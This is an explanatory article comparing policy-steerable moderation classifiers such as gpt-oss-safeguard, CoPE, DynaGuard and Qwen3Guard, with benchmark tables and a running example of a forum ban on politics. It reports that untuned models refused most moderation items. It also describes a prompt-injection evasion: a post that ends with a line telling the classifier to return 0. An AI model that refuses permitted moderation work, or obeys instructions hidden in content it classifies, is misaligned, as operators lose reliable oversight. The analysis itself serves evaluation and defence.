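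The tests also used only US English. Gemma supports other languages, but Chakrabarti and colleagues had not checked CoPE's accuracy in any of them or systematically audited the model for bias across demographic groups or cultures.

A policy so subjective that people can't reach the 0.9 threshold is unsuitable for contradictory training, although the authors see a benefit in having to spell out the criteria. Zentropi also warns that CoPE-B will fail if one policy applies several labels at once. An operator with several separate prohibitions would need to run the model once for each.

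CoPE was deliberately trained without policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Neither can be determined from the text alone, so two careful readers could disagree even if both understood the policy. For CoPE-B, Zentropi allows an exception when the operator supplies the necessary facts along with the policy. A list of polling dates would let the model check a post about when to vote, but there is no comparable list for a rule against posting "with intent to subvert the state".

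## gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning from a written policy

CoPE answers with a single token and gives no reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is slower because it takes a policy and a piece of text and writes out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. An operator who disagrees with the verdict can look in the reasoning for the definition or exception that led to it, then edit the policy.

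OpenAI published the weights of two versions, both fine-tuned from its general-purpose gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger version (120b) has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them at a time, and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller version (20b) has 21 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion at a time, and responds faster. Both accept only text.

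The operator puts the policy in the system message, the part of a prompt reserved for whoever runs the model, and the content to be classified in the user message. The output has two channels, one for reasoning and one for the verdict, so software can act on the verdict alone. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher settings take longer but let the model work through more sections of the policy.

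For the gardening forum, the reasoning might be that a march against a tax meets the definition of politics and that the exception for council allotment rules doesn't apply. The verdict channel would then contain only "1".

### Training, and the tool it came from

The model derives from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement fine-tuning on labelling tasks, and describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of the same approach. In outline, the training works like this:

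1. The model receives a policy and a piece of content.
2. It writes some reasoning and a verdict.
3. The training program compares the verdict with the one human experts reached.
4. Agreement earns a reward, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

Training rewards the model for correct verdicts. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), its technical report on the two models, OpenAI says that it put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning. The hope is that careful reading of the policy leads to correct verdicts more often than careless reading, so training reinforces careful reading anyway.

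The training examples determine how strongly this pushes the model to use the policy. Zentropi used contradictory labels, so a model that ignored the policy would get examples wrong. If OpenAI's experts mostly applied policies that matched ordinary ideas of harm, a model could earn many of its rewards by judging harm in general. OpenAI may well have used conflicting policies too, but its announcement and technical report don't mention any. Neither document lists the subjects of the training policies, so an outsider can't tell whether a rule about politics would be new to the model.

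OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner internally mainly because staff can change a policy faster than they could retrain a classifier. When the company launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and relaxes or adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches.

OpenAI reduces this load by filtering first. In biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. The first stage needs high recall because anything it misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 90% of violations and the reasoning model catches 80% of those, the combined recall is only 72%. A forum that used this arrangement to enforce a ban on politics would need a fast filter for political posts, and a keyword list that included "march" and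 "tax" would miss many of them.

### Writing a policy for the model

OpenAI and ROOST, the online safety organisation that later tested CoPE-B, wrote the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* for people who draft policies. The guide recommends organising a policy like a moderation manual, with headings and clear categories, and dividing it into four parts. The right-hand column below applies this structure to the gardening forum.

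| Part | Purpose | Gardening forum |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the model must do and how it must answer | Return 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. |
| Definitions | The meaning of key terms | "Politics" means parties, elections, protests, and national laws and taxes. |
| Criteria | What breaks the rule and what doesn't | Violation: inviting members to a protest. Permitted: explaining the council's allotment rules. |
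| Examples | Four to six short cases near the boundary | "Join the march on Saturday against the new tax": 1. "Join us on Saturday to clear the nettles": 0. |

The examples should include both violations and permitted posts, because pairs that are nearly identical show the model which detail matters. One of the guide's sample policies, on dangerous stunts, permits the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but forbids it when the user adds that they want to try a viral challenge.

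The guide also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which make it unclear when a rule applies. If two rules conflict, the policy should state which one takes precedence, and it should send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer. It should state the required output format near the top and again just before the examples. The output can be just a 0 or 1, the identifier of the broken rule, or a short rationale that cites the rules used. OpenAI says the model reasons more carefully when the policy requires a rationale, but the guide gives no figures for the effect.

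Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words, though the model can still give reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Platform policies are often much longer than the recommended range. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. The guide recommends compressing each category of a long policy to between 300 and 600 tokens, including one or two examples each of content that breaks the rule and content that doesn't.

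Compressing a policy may remove useful detail, though. Majumdar and colleagues gave several general-purpose models different amounts of Bluesky's policy and compared their verdicts with human labels. With only short descriptions of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Then adding the platform's statement of principles slightly increased flagging again.

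gpt-oss-safeguard was not among those models, and its best length may be different. Still, a drafter who needs to shorten a policy should probably cut the statement of principles before the exceptions. For a ban on politics the exceptions do much of the work, because they are what keeps the hosepipe complaints and the allotment rules on the forum.

The number of rules matters as well as their length. OpenAI found that putting additional policies in one prompt caused "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a much bigger effect when the rules depended on each other. The 120b model identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 2.0% of cases when it applied a whole policy of about 29 rules, and in 42.3% when it checked one rule at a time. Checking rules separately takes many more runs, so an operator with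 many rules has to choose between cost and accuracy.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI compared the two models with Safety Reasoner, with the untuned gpt-oss models and with gpt-5-thinking, its main reasoning model at the time.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
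| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, untuned | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, untuned | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are lower than the model's accuracy on a single policy, because OpenAI put several policies in each prompt and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the content correctly under all of them. If a model judges the content correctly under each policy with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k policies right with probability pᵏ. With five policies and 86% accuracy on each, it would score 0.86⁵, or about 47%.

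OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so any per-policy accuracy figure is only an illustration. To reach 46.3%, a model would need 68% accuracy on each of two policies, or 93% on each of ten. Converting scores to per-policy accuracy also shrinks the differences between models. With five policies, the untuned 120b model's score corresponds to about 80% accuracy on each, and Safety Reasoner's to about 88%.

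Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a post full of ambiguous slang may be hard to judge under several policies at once. When errors cluster on the same posts, more of the other posts are judged correctly under every policy. The true accuracy on each policy could therefore be lower than these conversions suggest.

Such a strict measure is useful because a useless classifier can get most individual judgements right. If every post in a test breaks exactly one of five policies, a classifier that always answers "permitted" would be right in 80% of its judgements, but its multi-policy accuracy would be zero.

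Fine-tuning raised multi-policy accuracy by almost 14 points for the larger model and by more than 11 for the smaller one. The gains on the other two tests were between 2.5 and 4.2 points. The training may mainly help the models apply several policies without confusing them. It may also have taught them how OpenAI's experts interpret OpenAI's policies, an advantage similar to the one CoPE had on Zentropi's own test sets. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the test policies out of the training data, so the multi-policy result is weak evidence of how well the models apply rules written by others.

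The other two tests have a different problem, which is that a model can get most of its score from a general sense of what counts as harmful, whatever the policy contains. The 2022 moderation set, which Meta also used for the first Llama Guard, covers conventional harms. For ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt adapted from some of its internal policies. The untuned models scored between 76% and 80% on both tests.

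OpenAI did not report separate precision and recall figures or a false positive rate. It also did not run a test like Song and colleagues' policy shift score, so the published scores do not directly measure steerability.

The smaller model did about as well as the larger one on the two public sets and trailed it by less than three points on multi-policy accuracy. The smaller model may be good enough for a short policy on a familiar subject.

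### Where the reasoning and the verdict can go wrong

OpenAI acknowledges the cost of gpt-oss-safeguard and says that trained classifiers can still be more accurate. It recommends considering them for more complex risks.

The reasoning may also be unreliable, which is a more awkward limit for an operator who wants explanations. OpenAI warns that it can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model "has been asked to interpret". For example, a model might apply a forum's ban on politics while reasoning about incitement, which the ban doesn't mention. The verdict could still be right, but the operator would learn little from the explanation.

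If the operator asks for rule identifiers, software can reject a rationale that cites a rule missing from the policy, but it can't tell whether the model interpreted a real one correctly. Citations may also help locate the source of disagreements. Majumdar and colleagues found that when two general-purpose models reached different verdicts on a post, they tended to cite different rules. When one model labeled a post rude and another labeled it safe, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. A drafter could use that pattern to find an exception that needs clearer wording.

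OpenAI also tested how the models behave as chatbots, a use it advises against, and some of the results matter more for moderation than the company suggests. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user message tried to trick it into saying the phrase. The 120b model resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78% for its untuned counterpart. The 20b model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its counterpart.

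A classifier faces a similar problem, because the system message holds the policy and the user message holds a post whose author may want to evade it. A forum member could end a political post with a line telling the classifier to return 0. OpenAI's test included no moderation policy, so this trick's success rate could be much lower or higher. An operator should test the trick before relying on the model, especially the 20b version.

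The models are also bad at recalling facts. Without web access, the 120b model gave wrong answers to 82% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. That makes it risky to use the model to enforce rules on false election claims or unauthorised assemblies unless the policy supplies the facts.

In OpenAI's multilingual test, the models answered general-knowledge questions as chatbots, with the questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The test didn't measure how well the models classify text in languages other than English. At high reasoning effort, the 120b model scored 83.5% in Chinese and 60.2% in Yoruba, against 83.6% and 62.4% for the untuned model. The test didn't include Russian or Uyghur. The low Yoruba score is a reason to expect trouble with Yoruba posts, but the high Chinese score doesn't show that the model can apply a Chinese policy to Chinese slang.

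### Political rules and refusals

There appears to be no published test of gpt-oss-safeguard on political rules. OpenAI suggested using it to find reviews that look fake or posts about cheating in video games. The ready-made policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) cover risks to teenagers, such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI did run BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored better than their untuned versions. But BBQ uses question answering, and a model that avoids social stereotypes might still treat left-wing and right-wing posts differently.

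Independent tests from 2026 don't show how readily the model enforces an operator's own rules on political content. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) included gpt-oss-safeguard-20b among 33 moderation systems, but it tested fixed harm categories rather than custom policies. SafePyramid does use custom policies, but politics is not among its ten subjects, which include fraud, privacy, defamation and discrimination.

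The closest use of a related model is in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). The researchers had the untuned gpt-oss-20b label tweets from November 2024 as not political, left, right or politically neutral. Their prompt counts a tweet as political only if it clearly refers to something such as public policy, a party or a candidate, and it treats unclear cases as not political. This is close to what the gardening forum needs, and it suggests the underlying model will at least attempt the job. The fine-tuned version may behave differently, and sorting tweets for research is a somewhat different request from enforcing a ban.

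*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) includes harsher political rules. Its strictest policy has categories for "Subversive Ideologies" and "Social Disharmony", and counts images of citizens taking part in state-sanctioned political processes as safe. gpt-oss-safeguard cannot process images, but someone could use it to apply the same rules to written posts.

It is also unclear whether the model would refuse to apply a rule it treats as objectionable. The only direct evidence on refusals comes from Zhang and colleagues. Given whole policies, the 120b model refused 0.5% of cases and the 20b model 4.0%. Given one rule at a time, they refused 0.1% and 1.0%. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, refused 7.9% of the whole-policy cases and 2.1% of the single-rule ones.

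The untuned gpt-oss models seem to refuse much more often than gpt-oss-safeguard. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) asked language models to moderate online comments, many of them insulting or hateful. The untuned 20b model refused to judge more than 90% of the items, and the 120b model refused 58.3% on a task that asked for every violation in a comment. OpenAI's fine-tuning may have removed most of this tendency to refuse, which would make sense for a model meant to review offensive material. But the two benchmarks use different content and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

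The low rates in SafePyramid also come from policies that most people would find unobjectionable, so they don't show what happens when an operator supplies rule (c) or a ban on criticising the government. An easy test would be to give the model the march post with the forum's rule and then with the state's, and count refusals under each. The test should also count wrong verdicts, because a model with a built-in judgement against censorship might answer "0" to posts that break the state's rule. The refusal rate would then stay at zero, and the operator would find the problem only by checking the labels.

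## Tests on rules the classifier was not trained on

A ban on politics would be a new kind of rule for CoPE, and may well be for gpt-oss-safeguard too. Few tests use political rules, so much of the evidence comes from tests with other unfamiliar rules. Several research groups have run such tests since 2025, mostly with rules that people or language models invented for the purpose.

### DynaBench: a company's rules for its chatbot

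Researchers at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One released the classifier DynaGuard and its dataset, DynaBench, in September 2025. DynaGuard is meant to enforce whatever rules a company gives its chatbot. According to *DynaGuard*, people wrote roughly 500 rules, language models expanded them to 5,000, and a manual review removed the ambiguous ones. Many of the rules have nothing to do with harm, such as "Do not give discounts". One published example, "Do not discuss religion", is similar to a ban on discussing politics.

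The test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training set. Its policies average 13.8 rules, with a maximum of 91, and the classifier must decide whether the chatbot broke any of them. Some policies forbid language that ordinary harm categories allow, and others allow language those categories might forbid, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. These items resemble political rules in that a classifier relying on a general sense of harm will get them wrong.

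The table compares F1 on DynaBench with average F1 on six conventional safety tests.

| Model | DynaBench | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, which DynaGuard-8B started from | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0% | 81.5% |
| WildGuard | 20.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner, a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning, had the highest average safety score but did very badly on DynaBench. Being good at recognising harm evidently doesn't make a model good at applying other rules.

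A training experiment supports this. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on different data. Safety data alone raised F1 on WildGuard's safety test from 41.0% to 79.6%, but on DynaBench only from 26.7% to 33.3%. DynaBench data alone raised the DynaBench score to 75.4% and the WildGuard score to 68.0%, even though it contained no list of harm categories. Training on DynaBench's varied rules therefore improved the safety score by 27 points, while safety training improved the DynaBench score by only 6.6.

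The test rules were new to the model, but the same team produced both the training data and the test. This gave the model an advantage in its 75.4% result, as CoPE had on Zentropi's own tests.

### Shuffling and deleting the rules

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether classifiers use the rules they are given. They first changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference. On the GuardSet-X test, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. The researchers did not reword the rules, so the effect of unfamiliar phrasing is still unknown.

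Next, they took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule while keeping the others, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B gave that verdict only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. Qwen3-4B without reasoning scored 64%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the model caught few violations in the first place.

If a forum dropped its ban on politics, DynaGuard might keep enforcing it. Llama Guard 3 had the opposite fault in Sadhu and colleagues' deletion test, where it called almost everything compliant.

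Li and colleagues then applied both changes to DynaBench, shuffling the rules in half the examples and deleting the rules that had been violated from 30% of the violating examples. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy dropped from 71.8% to 59.5%. Qwen3-4B's rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, probably because the deletions turned violations into permitted conversations and this model rarely flags anything. The altered test is therefore easier for a lenient classifier, and DynaGuard-4B's drop is a sign that it flags too readily.

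The researchers' own classifier, LPG, lost less than two points. They had trained it on freshly sampled and shuffled lists, so the same list almost never appeared twice. LPG reasons in ten internal steps without writing them out as text, which makes it about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

However, LPG's advantage shrinks on unfamiliar material. It reached 96.9% accuracy on GuardSet-X, 15 points above DynaGuard-8B, after training on other examples from that dataset. It was not trained on examples from PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether web-browsing agents break written policies. Its F1 there was 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for DynaGuard-4B and 87.8% for GPT-4o.

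### SafePyramid: exceptions, conditions and invented concepts

The hardest of these tests is SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, published in June 2026. They considered many of DynaBench's rules, such as a ban on emojis, closer to ordinary instructions than to safety policy. SafePyramid has 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty:

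- **L0** policies have about 16 rules that apply independently. Roughly half are distractors, which concern the subject of the conversation but not anything that happened in it.
- **L1** policies add exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter, for about 29 rules in total. The gardening forum, for instance, might allow posts about the council's allotment rules except in the month before a local election.
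- **L2** policies have about 33 rules, expressed through a fictional framework with its own concepts. The policy defines the concepts, so a model can't fall back on meanings it learned in training.

The model has to list every broken rule, usually five to seven. This table shows how often the list was exactly right when the model read the whole policy at once. Zhang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models this way, and the table includes six of them.

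| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

These scores understate accuracy on individual rules, because an answer counts as wrong if it gets even one rule wrong, as in OpenAI's multi-policy test. If errors on different rules are independent, GPT-5.5's scores correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule at both L0 and L1, and about 94% at L2. Its fall from 54.0% to 35.3% could be due entirely to the larger number of rules.

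The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gives about 94% at L0 and 87% at L1, so longer, interconnected policies do seem to cause it trouble. It did far better when it checked one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised, so the difficulty may lie mainly in working out which rules affect each other.

By checking one rule at a time, Zhang and colleagues could also test classifiers that can't return a list. At L0, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.5%, close to GPT-5.5's 47.8%. FlexGuard, a classifier with adjustable strictness, scored 26.7%. DynaGuard-8B scored 6.5% at L0 and 0.0% at L1, though it was the strongest classifier in its developers' own tests. Its L0 score would correspond to roughly 84% accuracy per rule, which is far too low for a policy with 16 rules.

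The researchers also looked at why models fail, and found that a common error at L0 is to match words without checking who is speaking or what they mean. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as ones the chatbot endorsed. Under a political rule such as (c), a classifier with this weakness could label "The unions are urging people to march on Saturday" as promotion, although the sentence only reports a call to protest.

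At L1, most models' errors shifted to exceptions. These models responded to one phrase that seemed to fit an exception but missed the context that ruled it out. At L2, errors involving conditions became more common. In one case, GPT-5.5 listed the conditions as broken rules instead of using them to interpret other rules.

More computation helps with the harder policies. On a score that tolerates a few mistakes, GPT-5.5 gained 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting they tried to the highest. Claude Opus 4.7's exact score at L1 rose from 33.3% to 41.1% on a sample of cases when it ran inside Claude Code, software that lets it work in steps and check its answers. Models released since June may do better.

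There is no human score for comparison, and people might also do badly. Someone who agreed with the answer key on 95% of individual rules would produce a perfect list for only 44% of 16-rule policies. Language models decided each label in the answer key by majority vote, and experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed.

### Vegan Respect, and a filter for each policy

In *PAM*, first posted in May 2025 and revised in 2026, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues tested a rule that, unlike rules about discounts or emojis, takes sides on a contested value. Under their "Vegan Respect" policy, a chatbot must "fully respect and promote vegan principles" and must not recommend animal products. Many people would disagree with that rule, which makes it a useful stand-in for a political one.

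The researchers also tested a rule on cultural alignment, which requires answers to fit the cultural, religious and social norms of Middle Eastern, Arab and Muslim-majority societies. Two more conventional rules cover content for children under 13 and medical advice. For each rule, three people rated several hundred or more chatbot answers. These are F1 scores, with reasoning turned on for DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard:

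| Classifier | Vegan Respect | Cultural alignment | Under 13 | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | 88% | 54% | 63% | 78% |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 82% | 25% | 52% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 79% | 32% | 62% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 77% | 43% | 69% | 77% |

The policy-reading classifiers did fairly well on Vegan Respect, and its one-sidedness did not seem to cause them difficulty. The policy lists meat, dairy, eggs and honey as animal products, so the classifiers can judge most answers without deciding whether people should eat those foods.

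The cultural rule doesn't state the norms answers must fit, so the classifier has to supply them. Human disagreement explains only part of the low scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.65 with each other on this rule, while the best model in the main comparison scored 0.48 against their average. A political rule such as "respect national values" would probably raise the same problem, while "do not endorse a party", with a list of parties, is more like Vegan Respect.

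PAM's own scores measure something different, because PAM is a fixed-category classifier. Fatehkia and colleagues start from a written rule and use language models to generate questions and both compliant and violating answers. Three models grade the answers from 1 to 5, two of which also helped generate the questions and answers. The researchers then train a small model to predict the grades. The trained model scores an answer against all 17 of the researchers' rules in a single pass, without taking the rules as input.

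PAM is trained on specific rules because most operators enforce only a few, which rarely change. A policy-reading model has to process the whole policy every time and be large enough to interpret rules it has never seen. PAM took about 0.01 seconds per answer, compared with more than a second for gpt-oss-safeguard. But an operator who adds a rule has to generate new data and train PAM again. The extra training doesn't always make the filter more accurate, as the scores on the rules for children and medical advice show.

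One of the 17 rules requires neutrality on controversial topics, which is closer to politics than anything in the table. The human-rated benchmark doesn't cover that rule.

### Instructions or examples

An operator can also show a classifier past decisions instead of written rules. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two methods in September 2026 on 4,000 Bluesky posts, many of them with images. The written rules were Bluesky's policy, and the examples were ten past decisions for each of the platform's labels, plus ten safe posts. Two researchers judged every post independently, and a third settled disagreements.

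On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples of each label. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42, while Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Fewer than 30 of these posts broke the rules, so small differences mean little.

Examples made some models flag more posts. GPT-5.6 caught 58% of violations with the policy and 88% with examples, but its precision fell from 31% to 27%. Using the past decisions most similar to each new post as examples worked much worse, because the models then labelled too many posts as rude. Examples also cost 2.7 times as much as instructions for Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6, so written rules seem the better choice for most operators.

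The specialised safety models did poorly with Bluesky's policy. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model used as its baseline, scored 0.44. Even Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to accept different policies, scored only 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general-purpose Mistral model it came from. Shieldstral also flagged 34% of the random posts.

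None of Bluesky's labels is specifically political, so political criticism should count as safe unless it is rude, intolerant or threatening. Two other parts of the study provide the closest evidence on such criticism. One is a set of 1,000 posts from organisations including news outlets, governments and campaign groups. The human judges considered none of these posts a violation. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 flagged none of them. Llama Guard 4 flagged 4.5% with Bluesky's policy and 15.3% with its own categories. But the posts come mostly from institutional accounts, and an angry post about a minister would be a harder test.

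When two of the researchers reviewed posts that one model had labeled rude and another safe, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. Heated political criticism will often fall between rude and safe in this way, where the benchmark's reference labels are uncertain. Majumdar and colleagues say expert labels for political and other subjective categories would improve their benchmark.

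### Uneven gains from policy training

Training on policies may mainly help with policies of a similar kind. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, compared classifiers on PolicyGuardBench, DynaBench and ATBench, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. These are F1 scores:

| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6% | 72.0% | 7.1% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.3% | 75.5% | 60.5% |
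| AgentDoG-4B | 60.6% | 65.9% | 71.1% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 64.8% | 74.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8% | 76.9% | 66.5% |

Each of the three specialised 4B classifiers beat the other two on the kind of material its developers built it for. PolicyGuard-4B also beat GPT-5.2 on web agents' policies, but it missed almost everything on ATBench.

UniGuard is a very small classifier that Pham and colleagues trained on 1,000 ordinary safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation or a log of an agent's actions. This raised its F1 on DynaBench from 56.7% to 74.9%, about as high as DynaGuard-4B, without training on thousands of custom policies as DynaGuard did. Much of a DynaBench score may therefore depend on handling long conversations and unfamiliar formats. Adding explicit safety policies to the training data mainly improved results on PolicyGuardBench.

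Comparisons between papers need some care. Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 77.0% for DynaGuard-4B on PolicyGuardBench, almost 18 points higher than the score Pham and colleagues measured. Different prompts and settings might explain the gap, but it is larger than most of the gaps between models in either paper.

General-purpose models and small classifiers now perform similarly on simpler custom rules. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.85 on two custom-policy tests for NVIDIA's four-billion-parameter classifier, compared with 0.83 for the best competing classifier. Turning on the NVIDIA classifier's reasoning did not change its average. Its training data included policies that keep a chatbot on a permitted topic, in areas such as healthcare and finance. A gardening forum's ban on politics is a rule of this kind.

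### What invented rules can show about political ones

An invented rule, such as a ban on discounts, is a good test of whether a classifier applies its policy, because the forbidden content is otherwise harmless. A classifier that fails this test will probably also fail to enforce a ban on politics. DynaGuard-8B's results after the rule was deleted give operators reason to be cautious about any political rule they might later withdraw.

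Passing a test of shop rules is weaker evidence of how a classifier will enforce political rules. A model is unlikely to have learned strong leanings about discounts, but it may well have learned some about protests, parties or governments, and these could make it flag too much, flag too little or refuse. Liu and colleagues found that chatbots' refusals varied with the country in a request, and a test of shop rules would not reveal that kind of variation.

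Benchmark designers also tend to remove the cases that make political rules hard to apply. The DynaBench team discarded ambiguous rules, and Zhang and colleagues dropped cases whose labels reviewers disputed. This is sensible for building a reliable answer key, but irony, coded slogans and borderline criticism are a large part of political moderation, so the resulting scores are likely to overstate how well classifiers handle it.

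Like ideological rules, SafePyramid's L2 policies can depend on specialised concepts. But a fictional concept is new to a model, whereas its training data contains a great deal about "subversion" or "extremism". That training could help the model apply a vague rule, but it could also lead the model to use a word's ordinary meaning when the policy defines it differently.

A better test would use matched pairs of rules. One policy could forbid criticism of a company's products and the other could forbid criticism of a government's decisions, with the same wording, exceptions and number of violations. If a classifier scored 85% on the company rule and 65% on the government rule, the first score would show that it can apply a policy of that form, and the 20-point difference would estimate how much the political subject affects its score. Adding a rule that forbids praise of the government would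 help to show whether the model favours one side.

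## Qwen3Guard and SingGuard: classifiers that ship with a political category

The only political content Meta's default list for Llama Guard 4 covers is false information about how elections work, and gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy at all. Two Chinese companies have published classifiers with a wider political category. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, learned its categories in training and has no mechanism for adapting to a new policy. Ant Group's SingGuard, from June 2026, has a default policy with a political section, but the operator can supply a different policy each time the model runs.

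A forum in Taipei or Leeds might want to use one of these models without its political category. The forum's operators can easily delete that category from the prompt, but the model may still flag political posts because of what it learned in training.

### Qwen3Guard's definition

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, covering 119 languages and dialects. One variant judges a complete prompt or reply, and another judges a reply token by token so the operator can cut it off midway. The classifiers use eight harm categories, plus a ninth for users' attempts to jailbreak the chatbot.

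One of the eight categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics", and its definition is narrower than its name. It covers the "deliberate creation or spread of false information" about government actions, past events or public figures. The information must also be "demonstrably untrue" and pose a "risk of public deception or social harm".

The march post passes under this definition because it makes no false claim. Harsh criticism of a minister also passes unless it contains a deliberate falsehood. Some insults could still fall under "Unethical Acts", a broad category that includes offensive language and defamation.

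However, Qwen3Guard's standard prompt gives only the names of the categories, not their definitions, so the model relies on what it learned about "Politically Sensitive Topics" from its 1.19 million training examples. Other Qwen models labelled part of that data by vote. Their safety labels matched human ones with an F1 above 0.9, but Zhao and colleagues don't give a separate figure for politics. If the labelling models tended to flag political content in general, Qwen3Guard may have learned a broader rule than the written definition.

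### The "controversial" label and the two modes

Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". "Controversial" means that whether the content is harmful depends on the context or on the application's policy. The operator treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Few training examples were clearly controversial, so the team created the label with this procedure:

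1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train two classifiers on the first half, one with extra unsafe examples and one with extra safe examples. The first will flag more borderline content than the second.
3. Run both on the second half, and label an example controversial if they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

(The technical report gives the two training mixes the other way round. This looks like a slip, because the team's own preliminary experiment found that extra safe examples made a classifier more permissive.)

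Both classifiers were trained on the same annotations, so they differ in how readily they flag content and probably much less in what kinds of content they flag. The two modes therefore work more like a sensitivity setting than two policies. A prompt that people in Beijing and Taipei would judge differently gets the "controversial" label only if it falls near the boundary between safe and unsafe in Alibaba's data.

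Alibaba tested the classifiers on its own Chinese dataset of politically sensitive material, called PolST. These are F1 scores, and I have added a row for a hypothetical classifier that flags everything:

| Classifier | Political prompts | Political replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 72.3% | 85.3% |
| PolyGuard | 48.3% | 46.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.8% | 28.0% |
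| WildGuard | 17.8% | 17.7% |
| Flagging everything | 75.8% | 66.7% |

PolST follows Alibaba's policy. The other classifiers were trained on different policies, so their low scores don't mean they are bad at classifying political content. Because the dataset is in-house, outsiders can't check whether its harmful prompts are all deliberate falsehoods or include ordinary dissent.

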